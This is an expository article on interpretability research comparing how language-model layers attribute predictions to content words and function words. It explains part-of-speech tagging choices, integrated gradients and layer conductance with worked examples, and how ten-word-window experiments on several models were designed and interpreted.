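# Content words and function words across the layers of language models

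## Word classes, layers and three different questions

Content words are nouns, verbs, adjectives and most adverbs, which have a descriptive meaning of their own. Function words, such as *the*, *of*, *and* or *she*, come from small closed classes and mainly mark grammatical relations among the words around them. Linguists use the distinction to describe grammar and to study how children acquire it. Researchers also use it to study language models, the neural networks that produce text by predicting one word after another. Such a model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. Training, rather than the model's designers, determines what each layer does. One way to investigate a layer's role is to compare how it treats nouns with how it treats determiners.

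Researchers running attribution experiments in 2025 and 2026, which score each word's contribution to a prediction, reported that early layers weight content words more heavily than function words and that this difference disappears in late layers. This may not mean that models process word meaning first and something else later. The interpretation depends on which words the researchers counted as function words, and even more on what their scores measure, since researchers using other methods have asked different questions about the same words.

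### What sets the two classes apart

*Explaining Contextualization in Language Models using Visual Analytics* (Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual criteria from theoretical linguistics for telling content words from function words. Content words such as nouns and verbs form an open class, which speakers can freely add to, while function words such as prepositions and determiners form a closed class, which is fixed. Content words can also combine with different kinds of phrase. *Think*, for example, takes a noun phrase or a whole clause, whereas a determiner takes only a noun phrase. Finally, a function word can't be separated from the word it goes with, as with *in* and *house* in the phrase *in the house*.

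Individual function words occur far more often, on average, than individual content words. Universal Dependencies is a project that annotates texts in many languages with one shared set of grammatical labels. For its English collection of web texts, *Treebank Statistics* lists 22 determiners and 6,084 nouns, counted as dictionary forms. The determiners occur 20,096 times and make up 8% of the text, while the nouns occur 43,075 times and make up 17%. The average determiner therefore occurs about 900 times and the average noun about seven. Function words also tend to be shorter. The ten most common determiner forms in the collection average 3.1 letters, compared with 4.8 for the ten most common noun forms.

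Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, examined 186 languages and found that in all of them a small set of function words makes up a disproportionate share of the text. To measure how much the grammatical partners of each part of speech vary, they took the words directly linked to it in the sentence's grammatical structure and computed the entropy of those words' categories, $H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, which is zero if the partners always belong to one category and rises as they become more varied. Function words had lower entropy than content words throughout. In English, for example, 89% of determiners attach to a common noun and another 7% to a proper noun.

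Yang and colleagues also found that function words sit at the edge of a phrase more often than content words, with a median across languages of 95% against 58%. However, the comparison leaves out pronouns, particles and auxiliaries, and the only content words it includes are adjectives and numerals.

The classes are named for a difference in meaning, but meaning is the hardest criterion to apply. A preposition like *in* marks a relation, but it also has a locative sense that *the* lacks. *Every* and *some* differ in meaning as plainly as many pairs of nouns do. *Content vs. function words* argues from a preliminary study of such quantifying determiners that both classes have lexical content and differ only in degree. Sevastjanova and colleagues also treat the distinction as a continuum. They place articles at the functional end, followed by prepositions, and put quantifiers, modal verbs and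 temporal adverbs such as *now* in the middle.

### One sentence, word by word

Experiments on thousands of words cannot weigh each case on a continuum, so researchers let a program, a part-of-speech (POS) tagger, assign every word a grammatical category from its use in the sentence. They then sort the categories into two bins. Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags* comprise seventeen labels: six for open classes, eight for closed classes, and three for punctuation, symbols and leftovers. Here is a sentence with its tags:

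*Oh*/INTJ, *Anna*/PROPN *was*/AUX *tired*/ADJ *then*/ADV, *and*/CCONJ *she*/PRON *did*/AUX *not*/PART *write*/VERB *down*/ADP *the*/DET *three*/NUM *names*/NOUN *on*/ADP *the*/DET *door*/NOUN.

INTJ stands for interjection, PROPN for proper noun, CCONJ for coordinating conjunction, PART for particle, and ADP for adposition, which in English is almost always a preposition. *Tired*, *write*, *names* and *door* are clearly content words, and *the*, *on* and *and* are clearly function words, but the remaining words are harder to classify.

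*She* belongs to a closed class, but it refers to a person and is the subject of *write*, a role nouns usually fill. *Then* has the open-class tag for adverbs, but it points to a time without naming one. Universal Dependencies' general guideline on adverbs, *ADV*, describes a closed subclass of such words and compares them to pronouns, though they still get the same tag as *quickly*.

*Did* is a plain auxiliary that carries the tense, while *write* describes the action. *Was* is a copula, a verb that links *Anna* to *tired*. An older Universal Dependencies guideline for *AUX* left copulas with the main verbs, but Universal Dependencies now includes them among the auxiliaries. This change in the labelling rules moved one of the most common verbs in English from the content words to the function words.

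Universal Dependencies classes *not* as a particle, along with the possessive *'s* and the *to* of infinitives. An early version of its particle guideline, *PART*, calls this "a slightly motley list". *Down* is harder to classify because the guidelines are inconsistent. The page on adverbs gives *write down* as an example of a particle that keeps the adverb tag, while the English page on phrasal verbs, *compound:prt*, tags these particles ADP. In one English sample of 70 such particles reported by Universal Dependencies, 62 are tagged ADP, seven ADV and one PART.

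That leaves *three*, *Anna* and *Oh*. Universal Dependencies puts numerals in the closed classes, although *three* specifies how many names there are. It puts interjections and proper nouns in the open classes, although *Oh* describes nothing and *Anna* refers to a person without describing her.

### Where studies draw the line

These cases have no correct answer. The problem is that studies classify them differently but use the same two terms. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), an early investigation of how language models use their context, counts every word that is not a noun, verb, adjective or adverb as a function word. Yang and colleagues use two definitions in one paper. When they count function words across languages, they include all closed classes except numerals. For their experiments, which trained small models on altered English, they include only determiners, adpositions,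 conjunctions and auxiliaries, 116 words in all. They had a good reason to drop pronouns. Deleting *she* removes a participant from the sentence, so a model might do worse because it lacks that participant, regardless of how useful the grammatical cue was.

*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) studies the vectors that models compute for each word. It compares function words (determiners, pronouns and adpositions) with content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). Proper nouns are left out of this comparison because a name refers to the same thing whatever surrounds it and needs no determiner. The paper does not analyze auxiliaries, conjunctions, particles or numerals at all.

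| Word class (example) | *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* | Yang and colleagues, count across languages | Yang and colleagues, training experiments | Vallisa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, verb, adjective (*door*, *write*, *tired*) | content | content | content | content |
| Adverb (*then*) | content | content | content | content |
| Determiner, adposition (*the*, *on*) | function | function | function | function |
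| Conjunction (*and*) | function | function | function | left out |
| Pronoun (*she*) | function | function | not on the function list | function |
| Auxiliary (*did*, *was*) | depends on the tagset | function | function | left out |
| Particle (*not*) | depends on the tagset | function | not on the function list | left out |
| Numeral (*three*) | function | content | not on the function list | left out |
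| Proper noun (*Anna*) | content | content | content | left out |
| Interjection (*Oh*) | function | content | content | left out |

The two entries that depend on the tagset come from the Penn Treebank, an older annotated corpus that *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* used for its comparison. Penn tags mark *did* and *was* as ordinary verbs, as the current Universal Dependencies guideline for *AUX* in English notes, and *not* as an adverb. A study that sorts words by these tags therefore counts all three as content words.

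The sentence about Anna has seventeen words. Yang and colleagues treat nine of them as function words in their count across languages and seven in their training experiments. Vallisa and colleagues treat five as function words and would set another seven aside. The attribution experiments give nouns and verbs as examples of content words and determiners and prepositions as examples of function words, and no list in the table classifies these four differently. A result based on these four should therefore hold whichever list is used, but a result about "function words" as a whole might not, particularly if pronouns or auxiliaries account for it.

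### How a sentence passes through a model

Before a model receives text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. *The* is nearly always one token, while an unusual noun may take three or four. Getting a result per word therefore requires matching the tagger's words to the model's tokens, as Vallisa and colleagues did for each of their four models.

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. Such a model looks up a starting vector for each token, and every layer then updates the vector at every position. The vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$, and one layer computes

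$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}.$$

The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, which gathers information from position $i$ and earlier positions, weighted by the relevance the layer computes for each. The term $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from a small network that works on each position separately. Because the layer adds both terms to the old vector, information can pass through many layers with little change.

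A slot is a token position at a given layer. In the lowest layer, the slot for *door* holds little besides the word itself. Ten layers up, attention has mixed in information from *names*, *write* and the other words, so a score for that slot also reflects those words.

To predict the next token, the model converts the final layer's hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Earlier words affect the prediction only through the information that attention has carried into that position.

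Attention in a decoder covers only the current and earlier words, which matters more for function words than for content words. In the example, *door* comes after the second *the*, so the slot of *the* cannot hold anything taken from *door*. The tagger, by contrast, can use later words. *That* is a determiner in *She knows that man* and a conjunction in *She knows that man is mortal*, but a decoder computes the same hidden states for *that* in both sentences because the words up to that point are identical. This ambiguity is common in the English web texts, where *that* is a subordinating conjunction 1,157 times, a pronoun 968 times and a determiner 192 times. Encoders, the other main family of transformers, can use both earlier and later words. Sevastjanova and colleagues examined BERT, which is an encoder, and two of the four models in Vallisa and colleagues' study are also encoders, so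 findings about the slots in these models may not carry over to decoders.

### Three questions about the same word

Suppose a model has read the example as far as *on the* and is about to predict *door*. The crudest way to measure how much each earlier word contributed to that prediction is to delete words and see how much the model's loss rises. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the word that actually comes next. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* did this with models of the generation before transformers. Deleting either class of word from the context beginning five tokens back raised the loss noticeably. For function words the rise was about 15%, close to the effect of deleting the same proportion of words at random. Beyond twenty tokens back, only deleting content words still raised the loss noticeably.

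Deletion also leaves ungrammatical text, so part of the 15% may come from the strangeness of the input and not from the information lost. The test treats the model as a whole, while attribution methods divide a word's contribution among the layers. The claim about early layers and content words comes from these methods.

A different question is at what depth the model's prediction of the next word settles. Here *the* matters as an output. Researchers convert the hidden states of intermediate layers into predictions and look for the layer from which onward the final prediction ranks first. They do this one position before the word in question, so for *the* in *on the* they examine the hidden states at *on*. By this measure, function words tend to settle earlier than content words.

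One can also ask what a word's own slot encodes at each layer, for instance whether the hidden state above *the* still identifies the word, reveals its part of speech, or reflects its neighbours. In a decoder, this question is hard to separate from prediction, because the same slot has to represent the current word and prepare the next one. Vallisa and colleagues observe that in the last layer of a decoder, the slot encodes the upcoming token instead of the current one. If an experimenter groups late-layer slots by their current word, the "determiners" group consists largely of slots where the model is about to predict a noun or an adjective.

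The answers can therefore differ without contradicting each other. *The* may contribute little to the prediction of *door* in the early layers, where *names* and *write* score higher. Yet the model's prediction of *the* may be settled several layers before its prediction of a noun would be. And the position of *the*, which starts with almost no descriptive content, may hold a lot of information about doors and walls by the final layers. The claim that content words matter early is about words already in the input, while the claim that function words come early is about words the model has yet to produce.

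## How a word's contribution is scored at each layer

An attribution method explains a single number. When the model's input is the example up to *on the*, this number is usually the logit of *door*, the raw score the model computes for that token before the softmax function turns the scores of all tokens into probabilities. A probability close to 1 hardly changes when the input changes, even if the input matters a great deal. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) uses scores from before the softmax for this reason.

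The two studies behind the claim about early layers measure words' contributions to different logits. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measures how much each word contributes to the logit of the predicted next token. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) compares attribution scores with fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, so it uses the word that actually comes next in the story. If a model expects *wall* where the story has *door*, the first study measures contributions to *wall* and the second measures contributions to *door*. When the next word consists of several tokens, the fMRI study normally uses only the first token.

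### From gradients to integrated gradients

Let $f(x)$ be the chosen logit for an input $x$, which consists of the tokens' starting vectors, or embeddings, $x_1, x_2, \dots$. The simplest score uses the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which gives the rate at which the logit would change if each entry of $x_i$ increased slightly. One method in the fMRI study adds up the absolute values of these rates to get one number per token.

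A gradient measures how fast the output changes with an input, which can differ from how much that input contributes to the output. In the linear model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, the gradient for $x_1$ is always 3, but $x_1$ adds 30 to the output if it equals 10 and nothing if it equals 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input accounts for this difference, and for a linear model the product is exactly the input's contribution.

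In a nonlinear model such as a neural network, the gradient times the input can miss a contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(1-x,\,0)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the product is also zero, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

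Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral input $x'$, the baseline. It moves in a straight line from there to the real input and collects the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the full change in the output. For a token, $x_i$ is a vector, so the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the results.

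Each short step along the path changes $f$ by the gradient times the step. These small changes have to add up to the total change, so

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It guarantees that the scores account for the whole change in the logit, but it doesn't determine how to divide that change among the words. Take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. On the straight path from the baseline, $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients assigns it the entire output of 1. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, raises the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the results, which gives each input 1/2. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of them seems "somewhat subjective".

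Integrated gradients collects gradients along a straight path. Among methods that use a single path, it is provably the only one that always gives equal scores to inputs that play identical roles. Later proofs also single out integrated gradients, using different assumptions. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of these proofs fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Integrated gradients is therefore a well-motivated convention, and a different convention could rank the same words differently.

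### Steps and baselines

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points on the path:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i')\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. Completeness provides a way to check the result, since the sum needs more steps if the scores don't add up to roughly $f(x)-f(x')$. Captum, the software library that both of Rahimi's teams used, takes 50 steps by default when it scores a layer and can report the remaining gap between the scores' total and $f(x)-f(x')$.

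The baseline is harder to choose because it has to represent the absence of information. A black image works well for image recognition, but no ordinary text represents the absence of a word. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting all embeddings to zero. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero represents the least important word possible, even though no real token has one.

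The positional-bias paper uses this zero baseline. The fMRI study instead replaces every token with token 0 in the model's vocabulary and uses the embeddings of that sequence as its baseline. Its conductance scores therefore measure the difference between the real text and a single repeated vocabulary entry. Since every score is a difference from the baseline, the choice of baseline can change which words score highly.

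### Carrying the score into a layer

Integrated gradients, as defined so far, gives each input word one score for the whole model. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to the inside of a network. A neuron here is any single number the network computes on the way to its output, such as one entry of a hidden state. If the input $x_i$ affects a neuron $y$, and $y$ affects the output, the effect that runs through $y$ is the product of two rates. Dhamdhere and colleagues put this product in place of the gradient and add up the results for all inputs. They call the total the neuron's conductance:

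$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Both rates are necessary. An earlier method, internal influence, averages only $\partial f/\partial y$ along the path. Suppose a network computes $y=-x$ and then outputs $y$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to $-1$, but internal influence gives $y$ a score of $+1$ because the output rises with $y$. Conductance also multiplies by $\partial y/\partial x$, which is $-1$ here, so it gives $y$ a score of $-1$.

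Conductance was expensive to compute in this form, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar and colleagues then showed that the sum over inputs collapses. Taken together, the terms $(x_i - x_i')\cdot\partial y/\partial x_i$ are simply the rate at which $y$ changes as $\alpha$ moves from baseline to input. So

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

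This is integrated gradients applied to a hidden layer instead of the input. As the input moves in a straight line from the baseline, the hidden layer usually follows a curve. Captum's layer conductance runs the model at successive points between baseline and input, multiplies each change in $y$ by the gradient at that point, and adds up the products.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also add up the conductances of neurons that belong together, such as those of one filter in an image network. In a transformer, the entries of the hidden state at one position belong together in the same way. Adding them up gives a score for the slot at position $i$ and layer $\ell$:

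$$C_\ell(i) = \sum_{y \,\in\, h_i^{\ell}}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

Completeness carries over. Whatever effect the input has on the output must pass through the hidden states of each layer, so over all slots of a full layer

$$\sum_i C_\ell(i) = f(x) - f(x').$$

The equation holds for each layer separately, so the scores in every complete layer add up to the same total, the change in the logit. In a model with twelve layers, the scores of all the layers together add up to twelve times that change. Conductance therefore does not divide a prediction among layers, as Nguyen (2026) points out in *IG-Lens*. Only the division of each layer's total among slots can change with depth.

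### A two-word example

A tiny network shows how this division changes. It has two input words, each represented by a single number, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and the baseline is zero. Like a decoder, it lets the second position take in information from the first but not the reverse:

- Layer 1 computes $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2 + 0.5\,x_1$.
- Layer 2 computes $g_1 = h_1$ and $g_2 = h_2 + 0.5\,h_1$.
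- The output is $g_2$.

The input gives $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 2$, $g_1 = 2$ and $g_2 = 3$. The baseline gives an output of 0, so the scores at each layer must add up to 3. Because the network is linear, its gradients are constant and each score is a gradient times a value.

In terms of the inputs, the output is $x_2 + 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_1 = x_1 + x_2$. The first word contributes 2 and the second contributes 1.

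At layer 1, the output is $h_2 + 0.5\,h_1$. The first slot scores $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ and the second scores $1 \times 2 = 2$. Half of the first word's contribution has already moved into the second slot.

At layer 2, the output is $g_2$ alone. The first slot scores 0, although it still holds the value 2, and the second slot scores 3.

| Where the scores are taken | First slot | Second slot | First slot's share | First word's total contribution |
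|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 of 3 |
| Layer 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 2 of 3 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 of 3 |

The first slot's share falls from 2/3 to 1/3 to 0, while the first word remains responsible for two thirds of the output. The network has only moved the word's contribution to another position, so the slot's falling share doesn't mean that the word has become less important.

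In any decoder, the logit depends only on the final layer's hidden state at the last position, so every other position at that layer scores zero, whatever word it holds.

### Two formulas for one method

The formula that Rahimi and colleagues printed in the January 2026 version of their positional-bias paper has a different index. It assigns a score at layer $\ell$ to the input token $s$:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_\ell(s) = (x_s - x_s')\cdot\int_0^1 \sum_{y \,\in\, N_\ell}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_s}\,d\alpha ,$$

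where $N_\ell$ is the set of all neurons in the layer. This formula tracks a single input word through every slot of the layer. It sounds like the better measure, since it concerns the word itself and not whatever has collected at the word's position.

The difficulty is that it can't show any change with depth. If $N_\ell$ is a complete layer, the chain rule gives

$$\sum_{y \,\in\, N_\ell}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_s} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_s}.$$

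The layer drops out of the equation, leaving the ordinary integrated-gradients score of the input word. In the two-word example, the formula gives the first word 2 and the second word 1 at both layer 1 and layer 2. If a study applied this formula to complete layers, the score for nouns would be the same at every depth of the model, and so would the score for determiners, apart from numerical error.

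The revised version of the paper indexes the score by slot, as in $C_\ell(i)$ above. The correction probably changed only the description, not the numbers. The January version already reported scores that varied from layer to layer, and the final layer's entire score was on the last token, as scoring by slot requires. That version also named Captum as its software, and Captum's layer conductance returns one value for each neuron in the layer's output, already summed over the input words. Captum's documentation lists a separate function for breaking the score down by input.

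The correction changes what the finding means. A high early score for *door* means that the slot above *door* contributes heavily to the prediction at that layer. In the lowest layers, this is nearly the same as saying that the word *door* matters, but the two claims differ more at higher layers.

### When the layer is incomplete

The chain rule argument requires every route from input to output to pass through the neurons in question. The fMRI study computes conductance over the multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer of each transformer block. The MLP is the small network that produces the term $m_i^{\ell}$ in a layer's update of the hidden state. The old vector and the attention term can bypass it through a residual connection. Transformers have one of these connections around each of the two parts of a layer, as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes.

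In the two-word example, suppose one scores only what layer 1 adds and leaves out what it copies. The layer adds nothing at the first position and $0.5\,x_1 = 1$ at the second. The output rises one for one with this addition, so the first position scores 0 and the second scores 1. The total is 1 instead of 3 because the other 2 reaches the output through the copied values, which are not scored. The first position's share is 0, compared with 1/3 when the complete layer is scored. The added term plays the role of attention here, but the same thing happens when one scores an MLP and leaves out the rest.

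Sublayer scores are still informative about the part they measure, but their total can differ from one layer to the next, and the remaining gap that Captum reports no longer shows whether the calculation used enough steps. Scores indexed by input word could also vary with depth here, because the chain-rule sum is incomplete. The fMRI study describes its procedure as the same as that of the positional-bias paper, whose formula refers to all the neurons in a layer, so it is uncertain whether the two sets of results measure the same thing.

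### From slots to words

The positional-bias paper divides each token's score by the sum over all tokens in the same input:

$$\widetilde{C}_\ell(i) = \frac{C_\ell(i)}{\sum_{j} C_\ell(j)} .$$

The shares add up to 1 at every layer, which makes inputs with large and small logits comparable. For a complete layer, the divisor is $f(x)-f(x')$ at every depth, so the division can't create or hide a difference between layers. For a sublayer, the divisor varies, and a divisor close to zero turns small scores into large shares.

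A share can be negative or greater than 1, because a slot can lower the logit. For example, two slots with scores of 3 and $-1$ have shares of 1.5 and $-0.5$. Taking absolute values would avoid negative shares but give up completeness. A token whose entries score 3 and $-2$ contributes 1 in total, but the absolute values sum to 5. The fMRI study uses such a sum of absolute values for its integrated-gradients scores of whole words, which aren't broken down by layer.

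Both studies then add up the scores of the tokens in each word. Rahimi and colleagues do this to reduce the influence of each model's tokenizer and to match the scores to part-of-speech tags. The total stays at 1, but a rare noun split into three tokens gets the sum of three scores, while *the* gets the score of a single token. The experiments repeat the calculation for each position a word takes in a ten-word window as the window slides over the text.

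### Why not attention weights?

A transformer's attention weights capture only part of a word's contribution. The model already computes them, they add up to 1 for each position, and using them as scores would require no baseline or gradients. Each weight sets how strongly one position draws on another, but what gets transferred also depends on the vector at the source position, so a large weight on a very short vector transfers almost nothing. The MLP then transforms the result, and later layers may not use it.

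*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which attention weights correlated only weakly with gradient-based importance and randomizing the weights barely changed a model's accuracy. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention-weight matrices of successive layers to follow information through the model, also leaves out the vectors and the MLPs.

Conductance includes all of these effects. Rahimi and colleagues chose it because attention weights do not measure a causal contribution to the output. But conductance is calculated without removing any part of the network, and tests that compare it with the effects of removal give mixed results. Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off filters in an image-recognition network one at a time. The effect correlated at 0.79 with the filters' conductance, at 0.07 with their activation and at 0.92 with gradient times activation.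 They caution that this test favors gradient times activation, because switching off a single filter is close to what that method calculates. When they instead picked five filters to tell image classes apart, filters with high conductance gave 69% accuracy, compared with 57% for those with high gradient times activation.

Shrikumar and colleagues ran a removal test on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. In both layers they tested, conductance predicted the effect of removing groups of neurons with almost the same error as a plain gradient times the neuron's difference from its baseline value, so the integration brought no measurable gain. Neither test involved a language model, where information moves between positions from one layer to the next.

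### Other ways to divide up a prediction

Other methods track which word a contribution came from and which layer added it, information that conductance by slot loses. Logit decomposition relies on every layer adding its output to the existing vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that the logit is therefore a sum of contributions from the individual parts of the model. In the two-word example, the last position starts with $x_2 = 1$, and layers 1 and 2 each add 1 from the first position. Logit decomposition credits each layer with the 1 it added, and these contributions plus the starting value sum to the output of 3.

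In this example, the first slot holds only the first word. In a real model, the slot of *names* holds a mixture of many words by layer 20. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) presents ALTI-Logit, a method that estimates what proportion of each slot comes from each input word and uses these proportions to divide each addition to the logit among the input words. This gives every input word a score at every layer, and unlike the scores from the January formula, these can change with depth. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), ALTI-Logit does not trace the MLPs' contributions back to the input words, so part of the logit is not assigned to any word.

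*DePass* (2025) tracks each input token's contribution more directly. It splits each hidden state into one part per input token and carries the parts through the model layer by layer. In the example, $h_2 = 2$ would consist of 1 from each word, and $g_2 = 3$ would consist of 2 from the first word and 1 from the second. At the end, the method calculates how much each part adds to the target logit. Comparing word types this way could separate a noun's own contribution from the information that other words have added at its position.

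Layer-wise integrated gradients, described by Suzuki and colleagues, scores the connections between slots instead. Within a layer, it measures how much each incoming slot contributes to the size of the change in each outgoing slot, and it can score attention and the MLP separately. Suzuki and colleagues tested the method on BERT with 1,700 sentences. How closely the separate scores agreed with the whole-layer scores depended heavily on the baseline for attention and hardly at all on the baseline for the MLP. In one sentence they plotted, contributions in the lowest layers came mostly from the token itself and its neighbors, while those in the top layers were spread across the sentence. They did not measure how general this pattern is, and the method doesn't show whether a connection matters for predicting the next word.

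Nguyen's IG-Lens divides the probability of one predicted token among layers rather than input words. It joins the hidden states at one position into a path, from a baseline through each successive layer to the last, and assigns each layer the change in probability along its segment. These changes add up exactly to the total. In a small Llama model answering a question about the capital of Vietnam, about 0.96 of the probability of *capital* had accumulated by layer 12, while the first token of *Hanoi* gained 0.70 at layer 15. Getting an exact sum over layers required leaving out a hidden state's influence through the layers above it, which conductance includes.

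## The experiments that compared word types layer by layer

A word's conductance score depends heavily on its position. The word just before the prediction often scores much higher than a word in the middle of the context, regardless of part of speech. Experimenters who compare nouns with determiners therefore have to control for position.

The positional-bias paper is designed to measure position, so its main analysis averages over words. Its January 2026 version also averages over positions to compare words, and this comparison led to the claim that early layers weight content words more heavily. The fMRI study made a similar comparison, but its result was less clear-cut.

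### A window of ten words

Both studies feed the model a window of ten consecutive words from a text. The model predicts what comes next, conductance scores every word in the window at every layer, and the window then moves forward by one word.

In the sentence about Anna, the first window runs from *Oh* to *write*. The second runs from *Anna* to *down*, so *write* moves from position 10 to position 9. By the seventh window, *she did not write down the three names on the*, it is at position 4. If the text is long enough, *write* appears in each of the ten positions exactly once. Words near the edges of a text miss some positions, and the fMRI study drops those words.

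Let $\widetilde{C}_\ell(w,p)$ be the share of the score that word $w$ gets at layer $\ell$ when it stands at position $p$. With $P$ positions in the window, the word's position-averaged score is

$$A_\ell(w) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\widetilde{C}_\ell(w,p).$$

The average score over all words serves as a reference value and is the same at every layer. The shares in each window add up to 1, and a text of $N$ words has almost $N$ windows, so all the shares in the text add up to about $N$. Dividing by the $P$ positions and by the $N$ words gives an average of about $1/P$, or 0.1 for ten-word windows.

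Every word appears in every position, so no word type can score highly just because of where it usually appears. But the design does not control for what the model has to predict next. When *the* is at position 10, the model nearly always has to predict a noun or an adjective, whereas after *door* a verb, a preposition or a full stop is more likely. This could explain some of the difference between determiners and nouns.

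A ten-word window also hides most of the text from the model. When *write* reaches position 1, the model has no earlier words, and the window that begins with *she* leaves out the name *Anna*. The positional-bias paper uses short windows so that models' difficulties with long contexts don't affect the measurement. An earlier version of the fMRI study gave a different reason, that ten words cover roughly one second of speech. That can't be right for its own material, since one of its stories has 957 words and lasts seven minutes and two seconds, so ten words take more than four seconds on average.

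### The texts and the scrambled control

The positional-bias paper tested four decoders: GPT-2 from OpenAI, GPT-Neo-2.7B from the research group EleutherAI, Phi-2 from Microsoft and Llama-3-8B from Meta. "2.7B" and "8B" are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

The models read eight English texts:

- two transcribed spoken stories, *Pie Man* (957 words) and *Shapes* (910 words)
- three Wikipedia articles, on Alabama, albedo and anarchism (735, 310 and 703 words)
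- three scientific abstracts (739 to 794 words)

That makes about 5,900 words in all. A ninth text served as a control and contained the words of *Pie Man* in random order.

The researchers averaged over words to get a profile of the ten positions. The profiles of different texts were almost identical at every layer, with correlations above 0.99, and the scrambled story produced similar peaks at the start and end of the window. The distribution of a layer's score across positions therefore depends mostly on the model and very little on what the text is about, which is a good reason to average over positions before comparing words.

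We can learn less about word types from the control, the scrambled story. The revised version of the paper leaves it out of the word-type comparison because it contains the same words as *Pie Man*, so including it would count them twice. That is sensible for a pooled average, but a separate comparison would have shown whether nouns' advantage over determiners comes from the words themselves or depends on the sentence, since scrambling left no grammatical structure around the words.

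### Content words above the average, function words below it

The January version grouped the position-averaged scores by part of speech and plotted them layer by layer. In the early and middle layers, content words scored above 0.1 and function words scored 0.1 or below. The scores then converged with depth until all the categories were near 0.1, a value that conductance necessarily gives them in the final layer.

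The researchers repeated the analysis with fifty-word windows on *Pie Man* and *Shapes*, where the reference value is 1/50, or 0.02. Content words again scored higher in the early layers. So the early difference isn't limited to ten-word windows, although fifty words is still a very short context.

The results for content words and function words are a single finding, because the average over all words is always 0.1. If one group averages more than that, the rest must average less: when half the words in a text are content words and they average 0.12, the other half must average 0.08. Since the scores are shares of a fixed total, they cannot show whether early layers draw more on nouns or less on determiners.

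Because the scores belong to slots, the result is better evidence about the words themselves in the lowest layers than in the middle ones.

The January version shows the parts of speech separately, so the way the researchers grouped them matters less than it otherwise would. The revised version counts every closed class except numerals as function words, as Yang and colleagues did in their count across languages. A small tagger from the software library spaCy assigned the categories.

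### The layer where a word scores highest

The January version also identified the "dominant" layer for each word, meaning the layer where the word's position-averaged score was highest. Content words mostly had an early dominant layer, while the dominant layers of function words were spread over more of the network. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3-8B, but it was weaker.

This sounds like separate evidence that different layers specialize in different words. In fact, most of it follows from the result about averages. Here are two words with invented scores in a twelve-layer model:

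| Word | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Dominant layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *door* | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1 |
| *the* | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 12 |

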